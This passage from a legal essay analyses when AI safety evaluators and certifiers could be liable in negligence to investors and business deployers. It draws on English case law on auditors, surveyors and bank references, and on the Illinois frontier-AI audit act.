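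Judges have differed on which investors can sue. In *Possfund Custodian Trustee v Diamond* (1996), another High Court judge refused to strike out a claim by people who had bought shares in the market after the first sale. He thought it at least arguable that a modern prospectus is also meant to encourage such purchases. An evaluator that writes a report for a flotation therefore shouldn't assume that only the original buyers could sue it.

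The funds' own expertise matters too. In a 1998 case about the failed bank BCCI, the Court of Appeal said that one factor in deciding whether an adviser has assumed responsibility is whether the recipient had other advisers. A fund that employs machine learning engineers and gives them access to the model will find it harder to say that it trusted the evaluator than a pension fund with no technical staff.

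### When the evaluator knows the bidder

Suppose instead that nobody commissions a report for investors. The evaluator has already published a report on its website when it reads in the newspaper that a rival company has announced a bid for the developer. The news does not change whether the evaluator owes the rival a duty of care, because that depends on what the evaluator knew when it published the report.

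An evaluator that makes a new statement after the bid is in a different position, as *Morgan Crucible v Hill Samuel* shows. In December 1985, Morgan Crucible announced a bid for First Castle, an electronics company. First Castle's directors urged their shareholders to refuse, and in one of their circulars they forecast a 38% rise in pre-tax profit. The company's merchant bank, Hill Samuel, and its accountants vouched for how the directors had prepared the forecast. Morgan Crucible raised its offer and won, then alleged that First Castle's figures were badly misleading.

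The dispute reached the Court of Appeal in October 1990 as *The Morgan Crucible Company Plc v Hill Samuel and Co Ltd*. A judge had refused to let Morgan Crucible amend its claim, and the court allowed the amendment. It thought it arguable that the directors, the bank and the accountants owed Morgan Crucible a duty, because they had spoken after Morgan Crucible emerged as an identified bidder and had intended it to rely on those statements when deciding whether to offer more. The court decided only that the claim deserved a trial, although lawyers sometimes cite the case as if it had found a duty.

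An evaluator could get into this position without meaning to. The developer's directors, fighting a low bid, might ask the evaluator for a short letter confirming that the latest model is safe to use with machinery, and print it in their circular to shareholders. Everyone involved hopes that the bidder will also read the circular and pay more.

A harder case than the old report or the new letter is one where the evaluator works on an ordinary report while knowing that a sale is under way. The litigation over the lorry maker ERF suggests that this knowledge is not enough on its own to make the evaluator liable. MAN bought ERF from Western Star and then discovered a fraud by an ERF employee, Mr Ellis. CMS's *Auditors and third party liability* explains that the seller's side was liable to MAN and tried to recover the money from the auditors, relying on their work on both the audit and the due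 diligence for the sale. The claim failed because the auditors had not assumed responsibility for the seller's use of the accounts in negotiating with MAN. Although the claim came from the seller rather than the buyer, the court was just as unwilling to treat an ordinary audit as a guarantee for a sale.

### The due diligence call

An evaluator can also take on a duty by talking. ADT, a security and car auctions group, wanted to buy Britannia. Britannia's auditors, the accountants BDO Binder Hamlyn, had signed off its accounts in October 1989, showing net assets of £36.5m. Willcock (1995), in *Court decision to spark stampede of accountants*, reports that the firm had no further contact with Britannia until 5 January 1990, when one of its partners, Martyn Bishop, went to a meeting with ADT at Britannia's request. An ADT director, John Jermine, said Bishop told him that he had no reason to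 change his mind and that the accounts showed a true and fair view.

ADT bought the company, and the accounts turned out to be wrong. Binder Hamlyn admitted that some of its audit work had been negligent, so the dispute was mainly about whether it owed ADT a duty. Mr Justice May preferred Jermine's evidence to Bishop's. He held that Bishop "stood by the accounts and thereby assumed responsibility to ADT" for the competence of the work behind them, and awarded ADT £65m.

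Binder Hamlyn had done no new work for ADT, and *Caparo* would have protected it if it had only carried out the audit. Huntley and Mirchandani (1996) concluded from the case, in *Liability of auditors*, that *Caparo* will not always protect auditors against third parties. Another High Court judge wouldn't be bound by the decision and might require more than a short assurance at a meeting, but an evaluator would be unwise to count on that.

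Suppose, in the example, the investor's analysts ring the evaluator before buying and ask whether it still stands by the stopping tests. The evaluator's lead researcher, who wants to be helpful, says yes. The evaluator now knows the investor's name, the proposed purchase and the exact finding the investor is worried about, and it has chosen to answer. Because of that answer, the investor may have a good claim where it would otherwise have had a hopeless one.

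A "yes" from the researcher would also be riskier than Bishop's answer. Britannia's accounts described a year that had already ended, whereas a developer may have retrained its model several times since the evaluator tested it, so an investor could easily take "yes" as an opinion on the current version. The investor would have much less to rely on if the researcher answered that the report described tests of one version in March and that the evaluator had done no work since.

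With interest and costs, the award against Binder Hamlyn came to £105m, Willcock reports, but the firm was insured for only £71m, so its partners had to find the other £34m themselves.

### Proving that the report made a difference

An investor who is owed a duty of care still cannot recover if they would have bought the shares anyway. In *JEB Fasteners v Marks, Bloom & Co* (1981), accountants knew that a company was in financial difficulty and needed outside money, and that someone might rely on its accounts. The claimants saw the accounts and took the company over. The judge found a duty of care but dismissed the claim, because the claimants had mainly wanted the services of the company's two directors and would have gone ahead even if the accounts had been accurate. The Court of Appeal agreed that they had failed to prove causation.

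The report need not be the only reason for the purchase, but it must have played a real and substantial part. An investor would look for proof in its own records, such as the minutes of its investment committee and the log of who opened which document in the data room. A valuation model that changed after the report arrived would be better evidence than a manager's memory. *ADT* gives an idea of what persuades a court. May J found that if Bishop had qualified what he said, ADT would have paused to reconsider, and that the more serious the qualification, the less likely ADT was to have bid on the same terms.

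Investors in AI companies may find it especially hard to prove that an accurate report would have changed their decision. Many people bought shares in 2026 because they believed that AI would transform the economy, and a fund with that belief might have dismissed a failed stopping test as something the developer would soon fix. If the fund's managers had already dismissed worse findings about the same company, the evaluator's lawyers would ask why this one would have stopped them.

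The court must also ask what would have happened if the evaluator had done its job. The public might still not have read an accurate report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review in May. A developer with a similar power might have blocked a report finding that its model did not stop reliably, and the investor would have bought in ignorance. The investor could reply that everyone expected to hear from the evaluator, so its silence would have been a warning. That reply is more convincing if the developer had promised a report.

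Someone who never saw the report has no claim in negligent misstatement, even if other readers' enthusiasm pushed up the price. Large groups of investors face a similar difficulty in showing that the information they were given made a difference. Macfarlanes' *Court rejects shareholder claim against directors for improper takeover recommendation* describes a claim by 5,803 current and former shareholders of Lloyds, who said the bank's directors should not have recommended its takeover of HBOS. The judge thought the directors should have told shareholders more about the emergency funding HBOS was receiving. The claim still failed because the shareholders could not show that fuller information would have changed the result of the vote.

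### Shares sold under a prospectus

When a company sells shares to the public, statutes give investors a separate right to compensation for false statements in the sale documents, so investors do not always have to prove that they were owed a duty of care. Outside experts can also be liable under these statutes.

Section 11 of the US Securities Act 1933 lets investors sue if a registration statement, when it took effect, contained a material falsehood or left out something needed to stop it misleading them. Possible defendants include accountants, engineers, appraisers and anyone else whose profession gives authority to what they say, if they consented to being named as having prepared or certified part of the statement or a report used in connection with it. An AI evaluator seems to fit that description, though no court appears to have decided the point.

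Section 11 is much more favourable to investors than *Caparo*. The investor must show that their shares came from the sale covered by that registration statement, but usually doesn't need to have read it. The investor also doesn't have to prove carelessness. Instead, the expert must prove that, after a reasonable investigation, it had reasonable grounds to believe its own part was true and did believe it. As an expert, it is not responsible for the rest of the document.

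Evaluators mostly give opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. Such an opinion may still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know. "In our view the model stops reliably" could therefore be actionable if the evaluator had tested a different model and didn't say so.

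An expert comes within section 11 by consenting, and a company that quotes or summarises an expert's report as the expert's own must normally file the expert's written consent. Rijo reviewed the 33 exhibits to Anthropic's October filing and lists consents from two auditors (exhibits 23.1 and 23.2) and none from an AI evaluator. The filing therefore gave investors no section 11 claim against METR, Accenture or any other evaluator as a consenting expert. Anthropic amended the filing before the sale, beginning with its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November, and only a consent filed with an amendment could have created such a claim.

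Anthropic mentioned evaluators in what it told investors. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company committed to embedding evaluators but made the rest of its plan for slowing the race to more powerful AI depend on the whole industry. If that statement were misleading, investors would have a claim against Anthropic, not the evaluators, because it is Anthropic's own account of its plans.

If developers did ask evaluators for their consent, the evaluators might react as credit rating agencies did. US rules once let companies include credit ratings in a registration statement without the agencies' consent. After Congress removed that exemption in 2010, the leading agencies refused to consent, and regulators soon had to let issuers of asset-backed securities leave the ratings out of their documents. An evaluator with a small budget would also have good reason to refuse, and investors might then learn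 less from the prospectus than from the evaluator's website.

The Public Offers and Admissions to Trading Regulations 2024 replaced the UK's prospectus rules when they took full effect in January 2026, but kept the basic scheme of liability. People responsible for a prospectus must compensate those who acquire the shares and lose money because it contained an untrue or misleading statement or left out required information. They have a defence if they made reasonable enquiries and reasonably believed the statement. The company and its directors are responsible, as is anyone who accepts responsibility for part of the prospectus or authorises its contents. An evaluator that did either when a developer included its report would be answerable for the report, even if it owed investors no duty at common law.

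After the sale, a different UK statutory scheme covers information that listed companies publish to the market. It makes the company liable to investors only for dishonest or reckless conduct by its senior managers, and it protects other people from investors' claims over the same information. That protection doesn't extend to someone who has assumed responsibility to a particular person for a particular purpose, an exception close to the rule in *Caparo*. An evaluator might therefore be safer if a UK-listed developer released the evaluator's report through the official channels for company news rather than on the developer's own website.

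### Which part of the loss the investor can recover

Suppose the investor overcame all these obstacles because the evaluator confirmed its findings on the call and the investor can prove it relied on the answer. The investor bought 500,000 shares at £100 each. If buyers had known about the stopping fault, the shares would have been worth £80 each that day. They later fell to £60.

| | Per share | 500,000 shares |
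|---|---|---|
| Price paid | £100 | £50m |
| True value on the day of purchase | £80 | £40m |
| Value after the later fall | £60 | £30m |

The investor is £20m worse off than if it had kept its money. It overpaid by £10m, buying shares worth £40m for £50m, and the shares it already owned fell in value by £10m.

The overpayment is the usual measure of loss when a careless statement leads someone to buy something for too much. The judge in *ADT* made the same subtraction: The Independent reported that ADT paid £105m for a company worth £40m, and he awarded the difference of £65m. (By coincidence, the price ADT paid was the same as the total award with interest and costs.)

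Working out the £80 figure would be the expensive part of the case. Each side would call an expert to estimate what the shares would have sold for if the market had known about the fault. The best evidence might be how far the price fell on the day the fault became public, although other news may have moved it too. If the developer were a private company with no daily share price, the experts would have even less evidence.

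Whether the investor can recover the loss from the later fall depends on what caused the fall. The leading case is *South Australia Asset Management Corp v York Montague* (1996), usually called *SAAMCO*. Lenders had made loans secured on property that valuers had carelessly overvalued. The property market then collapsed, and the lenders lost far more than they would have in a steady market. Many of them would not have lent if the valuations had been right, so in one sense the valuers had caused the entire loss. But the House of Lords held that a valuer who merely supplies information is liable only for the consequences of that information being wrong.

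Lord Hoffmann gave the example of a doctor who carelessly tells a mountaineer that his doubtful knee is sound. The mountaineer goes on an expedition he would otherwise have missed and suffers an injury that has nothing to do with his knee. The doctor isn't liable, because the injury would have happened even if the knee had been sound. The test is whether the claimant would still have suffered the loss if the false statement had been true.

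Suppose the shares fell from £80 to £60 because a rival released a better model. That release would have lowered their value even if the developer's model had stopped every time. The investor therefore can't recover the second £10m, even if it can prove that it would have kept its money in the bank had the evaluator been careful.

Suppose instead that the shares fell because the stopping fault led to accidents and lawsuits costing far more than anyone had expected. None of that would have happened if the evaluator's statement had been true, so *SAAMCO* does not rule out damages for the later fall. The evaluator would reply that the £80 valuation already allowed for the risk that the fault would be expensive, and that courts normally value shares on the day of purchase. The investor would need to persuade the judge to depart from that date, and could easily fail.

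*Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021) added a question that comes before any of these. The society offered fixed-rate mortgages and protected itself against changes in interest rates with contracts called swaps. Its auditors, Grant Thornton, wrongly told it that a method called hedge accounting would keep changes in the swaps' value from disturbing its accounts. When the mistake was discovered, the society no longer had the capital its regulator required, and it closed the swaps early at a cost of more than £32m.

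The lower courts held that this loss came from movements in interest rates and was not the auditors' responsibility. The UK Supreme Court disagreed. It said a court should start with the purpose of the duty, viewed objectively, and ask what risk the duty was meant to guard against. The society needed to know whether it could use hedge accounting to carry on that business with its existing capital, and the loss came from the risk that the advice concerned. Imagining that the statement was true is still a useful check, but it is secondary to the duty's purpose.

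An AI evaluator's liability therefore depends heavily on the reason for the call. If the investor asked about the stopping tests to help it decide what to pay, the £10m overpayment falls within the purpose of the answer, but losses from a general slump in AI shares do not. If the evaluator had also advised the investor whether to buy the shares at all, it might be liable for the whole £20m. An evaluator that lied could also face a claim for the full amount, because the courts are much less willing to limit a fraudster's liability. If the evaluator had only published a report on catastrophic risk, even the overpayment would fall outside the purpose of its work.

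The courts halved the building society's damages because it had used the swaps imprudently and was partly to blame for its loss. An evaluator could ask for a similar reduction if the investor's own engineers had never checked which version of the model the tests covered, and halving the £10m would leave £5m.

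## Deployers who rely on a report or certificate

The delivery company in the invented example, which lost £3m on unwanted stock, relied on the same website report as the investor. Its loss is also purely financial, so the rules in *Caparo* apply, but it starts from a better position than the investor. A stopping test is good evidence of whether to let a model place orders, though poor evidence of what a share is worth, so the evaluator can't easily argue that the company used the report for something outside its purpose.

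The company would have difficulty suing because the evaluator had never heard of the company and anyone could read the website. Some evaluators, however, produce certificates for sellers to show to customers, so their intended readers are clearer.

### A certificate made for customers

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that take actions, such as issuing refunds or changing records, as well as answering questions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs the standard and certifies, audits and insures agents. In August 2026 the accountancy firm KPMG announced that one of its platforms had qualified for the certificate after more than 900 technical tests. KPMG says the other holders include Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable.

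Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* lists six areas the standard covers: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. For a customer service agent, the risks include leaking data, inventing answers, obeying malicious instructions hidden in a message, misusing other software and failing to pass a difficult case to a human.

The assessor and the seller first define which product or agent the assessment covers, according to Sensiba, an accredited assessor. The assessor then gathers evidence about the seller's controls, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. Fieldguide (2026), a certified seller of audit software, describes testing with thousands of hostile scenarios drawn from real incidents. The process takes roughly four to ten weeks. A certificate lasts 12 months, but the seller must have the agent tested at least every three months to keep it.

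More than one firm may do the work behind a certificate. When Schellman, another assessor, takes part, it audits the evidence while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. A deployer misled by a certificate would have to find out which firm made the mistake before deciding whom to sue.

Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* on 19 October 2026 that AIUC had partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, to offer AIUC-1 together with a SOC 2 examination. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. The accountant examines how the seller runs its systems, while the AIUC-1 testers examine how the agent behaves. A buyer has reason to want both, because an agent can leak a customer's records even if the company that sells it has strong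 passwords and locked server rooms.

SOC reports and AIUC-1 certificates are openly intended for customers. The Journal of Accountancy describes SOC reports as independent assurance for the service company's customers. AIUC-1 certificates appear in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. AIUC's standards lead, Emil Bender Lassen, said that this would give customers, regulators and business partners "greater confidence in the AI systems they rely on". A deployer's lawyer would quote that statement to show that the certificates were meant for customers like the deployer.

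Businesses deciding whether to buy a certified agent look like the identifiable class that Lord Bridge required in *Caparo*, and they are all considering the same kind of transaction. There may be thousands of them, but the same could be true of the prospectus readers in his example. A regulator or business partner who consults the registry for some other reason would have a weaker claim.

### The surveyor and the home buyer

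The best English precedent for a deployer is the House of Lords' decision in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989). Mrs Smith wanted to buy a house for £18,000 and needed to borrow £3,500. A statute required her lender, the Abbey National, to obtain a written valuation report, so it hired the surveyors Eric S Bush. Mrs Smith paid the lender an inspection fee of £36.89. The surveyors valued the house at £16,500 and reported that it needed no essential repairs. The lender gave her a copy of the report, and she bought the house.

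Somebody had removed two first-floor chimney breasts and left the chimneys above unsupported. Eighteen months later, bricks fell through the roof into the loft and the main bedroom.

The judges heard her case together with *Harris v Wyre Forest District Council*. Mr and Mrs Harris had applied to their council for a mortgage and paid £22 towards a valuation and administration. They relied on the loan offer, not the valuation report. The council offered £8,505 on a £9,000 house and asked for only minor work, so they assumed its valuer had found no serious defects. Three years later, one builder quoted £13,000 to make the house safe and another refused to quote.

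Both sets of buyers won. They had signed forms disclaiming responsibility for the valuations, but a statute on unfair terms defeated the disclaimers. Estates Gazette's *Smith v Eric S Bush (a firm)* summarises the relationship between valuer and buyer as "akin to contract". Lord Templeman stressed that the valuer took the job knowing that the buyer had paid the fee and would probably rely on the valuation. Lord Griffiths pointed to evidence that about 90% of buyers relied on the lender's valuation and that surveyors knew this. He also thought the liability was manageable, because the house was modest and the valuer owed the duty to this buyer and not to later owners.

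The *Harris* appeal is relevant to a deployer that has seen only an AIUC-1 badge on a sales page. The couple recovered damages because the loan offer had conveyed the gist of the valuation. A badge similarly shows that the agent passed, which may be all the deployer needed to know, though it shows very little about how the agent would perform in that deployer's warehouse.

*Smith* can also expose individual employees to personal liability. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), a mother and daughter bought a house relying on a valuation signed by Mr Babb, whose employer later became insolvent. The trial judge thought *Smith* required him to find that Mr Babb personally owed them a duty, and a majority of the Court of Appeal agreed. A researcher who signs a certificate for an evaluator with little insurance might therefore want to check what the policy covers.

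### A household and a business compared

Mrs Smith paid for the valuation, although she didn't hire the valuer. A deployer helps pay for a certificate only through the price of the product. Still, certifiers get work because sellers' customers want certificates, which is similar to Lord Griffiths's point that the surveyor got the work only because the buyer was willing to pay.

A more important difference is that the evaluator works for the seller. The Abbey National was lending against the house and had its own reasons to want the house to be sound, whereas a developer wants to make a sale. Mulcahy and Tan explain that courts treat one side's reliance on the other side's lawyer in a transaction as "presumptively inappropriate". In the BCCI litigation, the Court of Appeal similarly distinguished between people dealing at arm's length and people "on the same side of the fence".

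But people expect a lawyer to take the client's side, whereas a certifier advertises its independence. An evaluator that charged the developer for an independent opinion would struggle to argue that the developer's customers were unreasonable to believe it was independent.

The buyers in *Smith* and *Harris* could have commissioned their own surveys, and the council's form had advised the Harrises to do so. They won anyway because people buying modest houses seldom commissioned their own. Lord Griffiths left open whether the same would apply to industrial property, large blocks of flats and very expensive houses, where a prudent buyer might be expected to get a separate survey.

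In 2011 the Court of Appeal refused to extend *Smith* to a man who had bought a flat to let. According to Maitland Chambers' summary, *Emmet Thomas Scullion v Bank Of Scotland Plc (T/A Colleys) (2011)*, there was no inherent likelihood that such a buyer would rely on the lender's valuation instead of getting his own. The decision weakens deployers' position, since nearly all of them are buying for business. If the owner of one rental flat should have arranged his own valuation, a court is unlikely to treat a bank deploying AI, with its own security department, like Mrs Smith.

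A deployer can also check some things more easily than an outsider can evaluate a frontier model's inner workings. If the seller offers a trial, the deployer can tell the agent to stop and see whether it does. But few businesses could run thousands of attacks every quarter, and a certificate would be of little use if every customer had to repeat the tests.

The outcome may therefore depend on evidence about how businesses buy agents. If a deployer could show that most companies of its size accept AIUC-1 certificates without further testing, it would have evidence similar to the 90% figure in *Smith*. KPMG's announcement helps the evaluator somewhat, because it describes an AIUC-1 consortium of more than 250 security leaders from the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies, which have the staff to make their own inquiries.

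Large companies can also bargain. A bank buying 10,000 licences can refuse to sign until the evaluator agrees in writing to be answerable to it, and if the bank signed without that agreement, a judge may wonder why. A delivery company with a dozen office staff buys on the seller's standard terms and probably never speaks to the evaluator. It has a better claim to be treated like a household, although the court would have to go further than *Scullion* suggests.

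### The Playboy Club's reference

In October 2010, Hassan Barakat asked the London Playboy Club to let him cash cheques for up to £800,000. The club wanted a bank reference for twice that amount but didn't want the bank to know that the money was for gambling, so an associated company, Burlington Street Services, asked for the reference without mentioning the club. BNL, an Italian bank, replied to Burlington that Mr Barakat was trustworthy for up to £1.6m in any one week.

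BNL had no reasonable basis for saying so. It didn't open an account for him until two days after it sent the reference, and the balance stayed at nil until it closed the account. The club increased the facility to £1.25m, and Mr Barakat drew two cheques for that amount. He gambled for four days and went back to Lebanon with his winnings. Both cheques bounced, and the club lost £802,940.

The club's claim also failed, in the UK Supreme Court's *Banca Nazionale del Lavoro SPA v Playboy Club London Limited and others* (2018). BNL had owed a duty only to Burlington, which had suffered no loss, so the club could not recover its own. Lord Sumption accepted that BNL may not have cared who was asking, but reasoned that being equally willing to assume a duty to the club did not mean BNL had assumed one.

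He also made the test for passing on a statement stricter than the parties had suggested. A speaker doesn't owe a duty to a third party just because the speaker knows the recipient will probably show them the statement. The statement's known purpose must include the third party receiving it and relying on it.

Lord Mance agreed that the claim failed, but he thought the club should have won if Burlington had asked on behalf of an unnamed client, or if BNL had given the reference for the benefit of any client to whom Burlington might show it. He also wouldn't have rejected the claim because BNL didn't know about the gambling. BNL had asked nothing about the intended commitment, so it had taken the risk of whatever that turned out to be.

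### Buying through a marketplace or reseller

Many deployers buy from a reseller, or from a marketplace where a cloud computing company lists other firms' software. A reseller might ask an evaluator for a report to help it decide whether to stock an agent, then months later email the report to a delivery company that is unsure whether to buy the agent. The evaluator may well have guessed that this would happen, but the report's known purpose was to help the reseller choose its stock. The delivery company is in much the same position as the Playboy Club.

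The reseller could have improved its customer's position by telling the evaluator that it wanted something to show to buyers. Showing it to them would then have been part of the report's known purpose. On Lord Mance's approach, the evaluator wouldn't have needed to know any buyer's name. His remarks on this were not necessary to the decision, and the other three judges agreed with Lord Sumption, but the two judgments are consistent.

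Similarly, if AIUC lets a seller display its certificate beside the "buy" button on a marketplace listing, the seller obtained that certificate for the people reading the listing. Buyers have a much weaker argument that the evaluator owed them a duty of care if the seller uploads a confidential technical report written for its own engineers. Lord Mance thought BNL's defence was stronger because it had marked its reference as confidential, and SOC 2 reports come with limits on who may use them.

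Secrecy can also leave a large deployer unable to sue. A retailer that wants to hide its plans from rivals might send a consultant to question the evaluator in the consultant's own name. The Playboy Club did almost exactly this. The consultant could instead say that it was asking for a client who would rely on the answer, without naming the retailer.

### Three deployers

The table compares three deployers who use the same agent and lose money because of the same careless test.

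| How the deployer learned of the result | Did the evaluator know of this reader? | Did it know what the reader was deciding? | Is a duty of care likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It read a public research report | Only as a member of the public | Not specifically | No |
| The seller sent a certificate in a sales pack | As one of the seller's prospective customers | Yes, whether to buy the certified agent | Arguable, and more so for a small business |
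| The evaluator's engagement named it | By name | Yes, in detail | Yes, unless the terms exclude it |

METR's summary of how far Claude Mythos 5.1 could carry out AI research shows why a deployer has little basis for suing over a public report. A company that used it to choose software for its warehouse would have no relationship with METR and would be asking a different question from the one METR studied. The delivery company in the example has a stronger case on relevance, because it wanted to know whether the model stopped when told. It would still have to show that the evaluator expected the developer's customers to use the website when choosing a model, not merely that some might.

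A deployer named in the engagement has much less to prove than a customer who received the report in the seller's sales pack and has to win the argument about *Smith* and *Scullion*. The named deployer resembles the investor whom Denning would have protected in *Candler*. It can ask the evaluator to test the conditions in its own warehouse, and it may be able to enforce the contract under the 1999 statute. But a precise description of its plans also helps define the limits of the evaluator's duty.

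### A model updated after the tests

Mrs Smith's chimneys were already unsupported when the surveyor inspected the house, but an AI agent can change after its tests. A week later, the seller can rewrite its instructions, connect it to new software or replace the underlying model.

Take an agent that passes careful tests on 1 March. The seller replaces its model on 10 March, and in April the new version starts leaking files. The evaluator told the truth about the version it tested. A dated research report on a named version gives a deployer no good reason to trust a later one. (In the invented example, by contrast, the evaluator had tested an old version without noticing, so its report was false from the beginning.)

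A deployer relying on a 12-month certificate has a stronger argument. It bought the agent in April, while the certificate was still valid, and the certifier had promised regular testing. The certifier would answer that a reasonable buyer knows an agent tested every three months can change between tests. That seems right for a fault that appears between two properly conducted tests, unless the certifier had also undertaken to review every significant update.

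The certifier would be much worse off if the agent failed its June test and the certificate stayed on the registry. A business that bought the agent in July would have relied on a certificate that the certifier knew was out of date, and might even allege dishonesty. A business that had bought in May would have to argue that the certifier should have warned it. English courts are reluctant to impose liability for failing to speak, but a certifier that undertakes to retest an agent every quarter may also have undertaken to act on a bad result.

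### Uses outside the tested conditions

Suppose the evaluator had tested the stopping command in an office, on a reliable connection, with one person giving instructions, but the delivery company used the agent to steer robots through streets with an unreliable mobile signal. In *Candler*, Denning limited the accountants' duty to the investment they knew about. The evaluator would likewise argue that it had not been asked to consider street robots.

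The strength of this argument depends partly on how the evaluator worded its findings. "The agent stops when told" resembles BNL's reference, which covered any financial commitment up to the stated sum. If Lord Mance was right, an evaluator that writes so broadly has little ground to object when a customer relies on the statement as written. The evaluator would be safer reporting that the agent stopped in 498 of 500 office tests on a wired connection.

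Misreading of this kind is easy to foresee. Desai (2026), whose company sells AI assurance, warns in *Schellman CEO* that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement of a system. Her warning doesn't make careless reading reasonable, but a deployer that has seen only a badge, with no description of the tests, has a better excuse than one that received the full report and skipped the page on scope.

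Departing from the tested conditions shouldn't defeat a deployer's claim if the departure made no difference to the loss. For example, an agent tested only in English might be used in French. If it leaks records because of a flaw that competent English tests would have exposed, the change of language didn't cause the loss.

### Compensation the deployer pays to its customers

A deployer's largest loss may be money it has to pay other people. If the delivery company's agent leaks 10,000 customers' addresses and the company must pay each customer £50, it loses £500,000. This is the company's own financial loss, whatever kind of harm its customers suffered.

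Following *Manchester Building Society*, a court would ask what risk the evaluator's duty was meant to guard against. Businesses worry about data leaks largely because they have to compensate the people affected, so that compensation seems to fall within the purpose of a certificate covering data leakage. Refunds for late parcels probably fall outside it. The company would also have to show that it was liable to its customers or had settled their claims reasonably, which would be difficult for vouchers it sent to restore goodwill.

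The size of the liability could be a stronger objection. Lord Sumption said in *Playboy Club* that a speaker's knowledge of the transaction can limit the responsibility it assumes when nobody has mentioned a financial limit. BNL's reference contained a figure of £1.6m, whereas a certificate may contain none. If 200 deployers used the same agent and each had to pay 10,000 customers £50, one careless test could cost the evaluator £100m. Lord Griffiths had been reassured that the duty was owed to only one buyer of one modest house. An evaluator could use this contrast to argue for a narrower duty or none.

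The deployer's one other possible way to recover money from the evaluator is the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets a person who is liable for someone's damage recover a share from anyone else liable to the same victim for the same damage. The delivery company's customers have probably never heard of the evaluator, so they are unlikely to have a claim against it for purely financial loss. Without such a claim, the company can't use the Act and must rely on a duty that the evaluator owed to the company itself.

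## Audits that a law requires

Touche Ross escaped liability in *Caparo* largely because of the judges' view of why Parliament required company audits. If Lord Oliver had agreed with Bingham that audits should also help people decide whether to invest, Caparo would have had a much better case.

Most AI evaluation is voluntary, so it has no statutory purpose to argue about. But in July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require audits of the largest AI developers. Anyone who sues over one of these audits will have to show whom the legislature wanted to protect, and from what kind of loss.

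### Audits made for someone else's protection

English solicitors hold large sums of their clients' money. The Solicitors Act 1974 required each firm to send the Law Society, then the profession's regulator, a yearly accountant's report on whether the firm had followed the rules for handling that money. KPMG wrote these reports for a firm whose partners were stealing from clients. The Law Society paid the victims from its compensation fund, then sued KPMG, alleging that competent reports would have alerted the Society to the thefts.

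KPMG's contract was with the solicitors, but in *Law Society v KPMG Peat Marwick* (2000) the Court of Appeal held that it also owed the Law Society a duty of care. The reports were meant to help the Society decide whether to step in, and stepping in late would cost its fund money. There was little risk of indeterminate liability, because there was only one claimant, and its loss depended on how much client money one firm could steal.

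In *Andrew v Kounnis Freeman* (1999), a regulator relied on an ordinary company audit. The Civil Aviation Authority wanted to see a travel company's audited accounts before renewing its licence. The company later collapsed, and a trust that helps holidaymakers when travel firms fail had to pay. Its trustees sued the auditors. The Court of Appeal thought it arguable that the auditors had assumed responsibility, since they knew the regulator was waiting for the accounts and would use them to decide whether to renew the licence. As in *Morgan Crucible*, the court decided only that the claim should go to trial.

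In both cases the money came from a body that protects the public, but in the New Zealand case *Price Waterhouse v Kwan* (1999), the people who needed protection sued for themselves. They were clients of a law firm who had lost their investments and blamed careless audits by Price Waterhouse, the firm's auditor. The Court of Appeal found the relationship between the auditor and the clients close enough for a duty of care, because the audits were meant to protect clients' money.

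The clients in *Kwan* had a stronger claim than Caparo because they wanted the audit to do what the law intended, and they belonged to a limited group, the people whose money the firm was handling. An AI evaluator would be in a similar position to the auditor in *Kwan* if, say, a health regulator refused to license a diagnostic model without its report. The evaluator would know who would read the report and what decision depended on it.

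### What the Illinois Act requires

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information, but neither state made them hire anyone to check it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only a "large frontier developer" needs an audit, meaning a developer of such models that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500m in the previous calendar year. It must commission an audit every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

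The evaluator examines whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer must also publish certain information about each new model and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk.

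Such an audit mostly checks whether the developer kept its promises. The Act lists the topics a framework must cover but lets the developer choose its own danger thresholds, so a developer could faithfully follow a weak framework and receive a clean report. The ban on misleading statements does require some assessment of the risk itself, since an evaluator can hardly tell whether a claim about risk is misleading without considering how large the risk is. But a developer does not break the ban if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

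The evaluator must be competent and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". This requirement could help a claimant prove carelessness, which is difficult when evaluators have no agreed methods. However, the Act does not identify any standards for auditing AI safety. There may also be few qualified evaluators. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience.

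Neither the developer nor the evaluator may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so someone may argue that METR's free access to developers' models counts as one.

The evaluator's report has to:

- describe whether the developer has substantially complied, and explain any material deviations;
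- assess the developer's internal controls in detail;
- set out the methods used and the kind of information examined;
- name the people who did the work and disclose their conflicts of interest; and
- carry the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results.

In England, that signature could make the lead auditor personally liable, as in *Merrett v Babb*.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy on its website, with a high-level summary of the findings. It also sends the redacted report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The evaluator sees the unredacted material but the public does not, and the Act exempts any unredacted report held by the state from freedom of information requests. If the report is accurate but the summary makes the findings look better than they are, a misled reader's claim should be against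 the developer, which published the summary.

A developer that breaks the Act faces a civil penalty of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for each later one. The Act sets no penalty for an evaluator that audits carelessly. It does not make evaluators liable to third parties, give them immunity, limit what they might owe or require them to buy insurance.

### Who could use the Illinois Act in a claim

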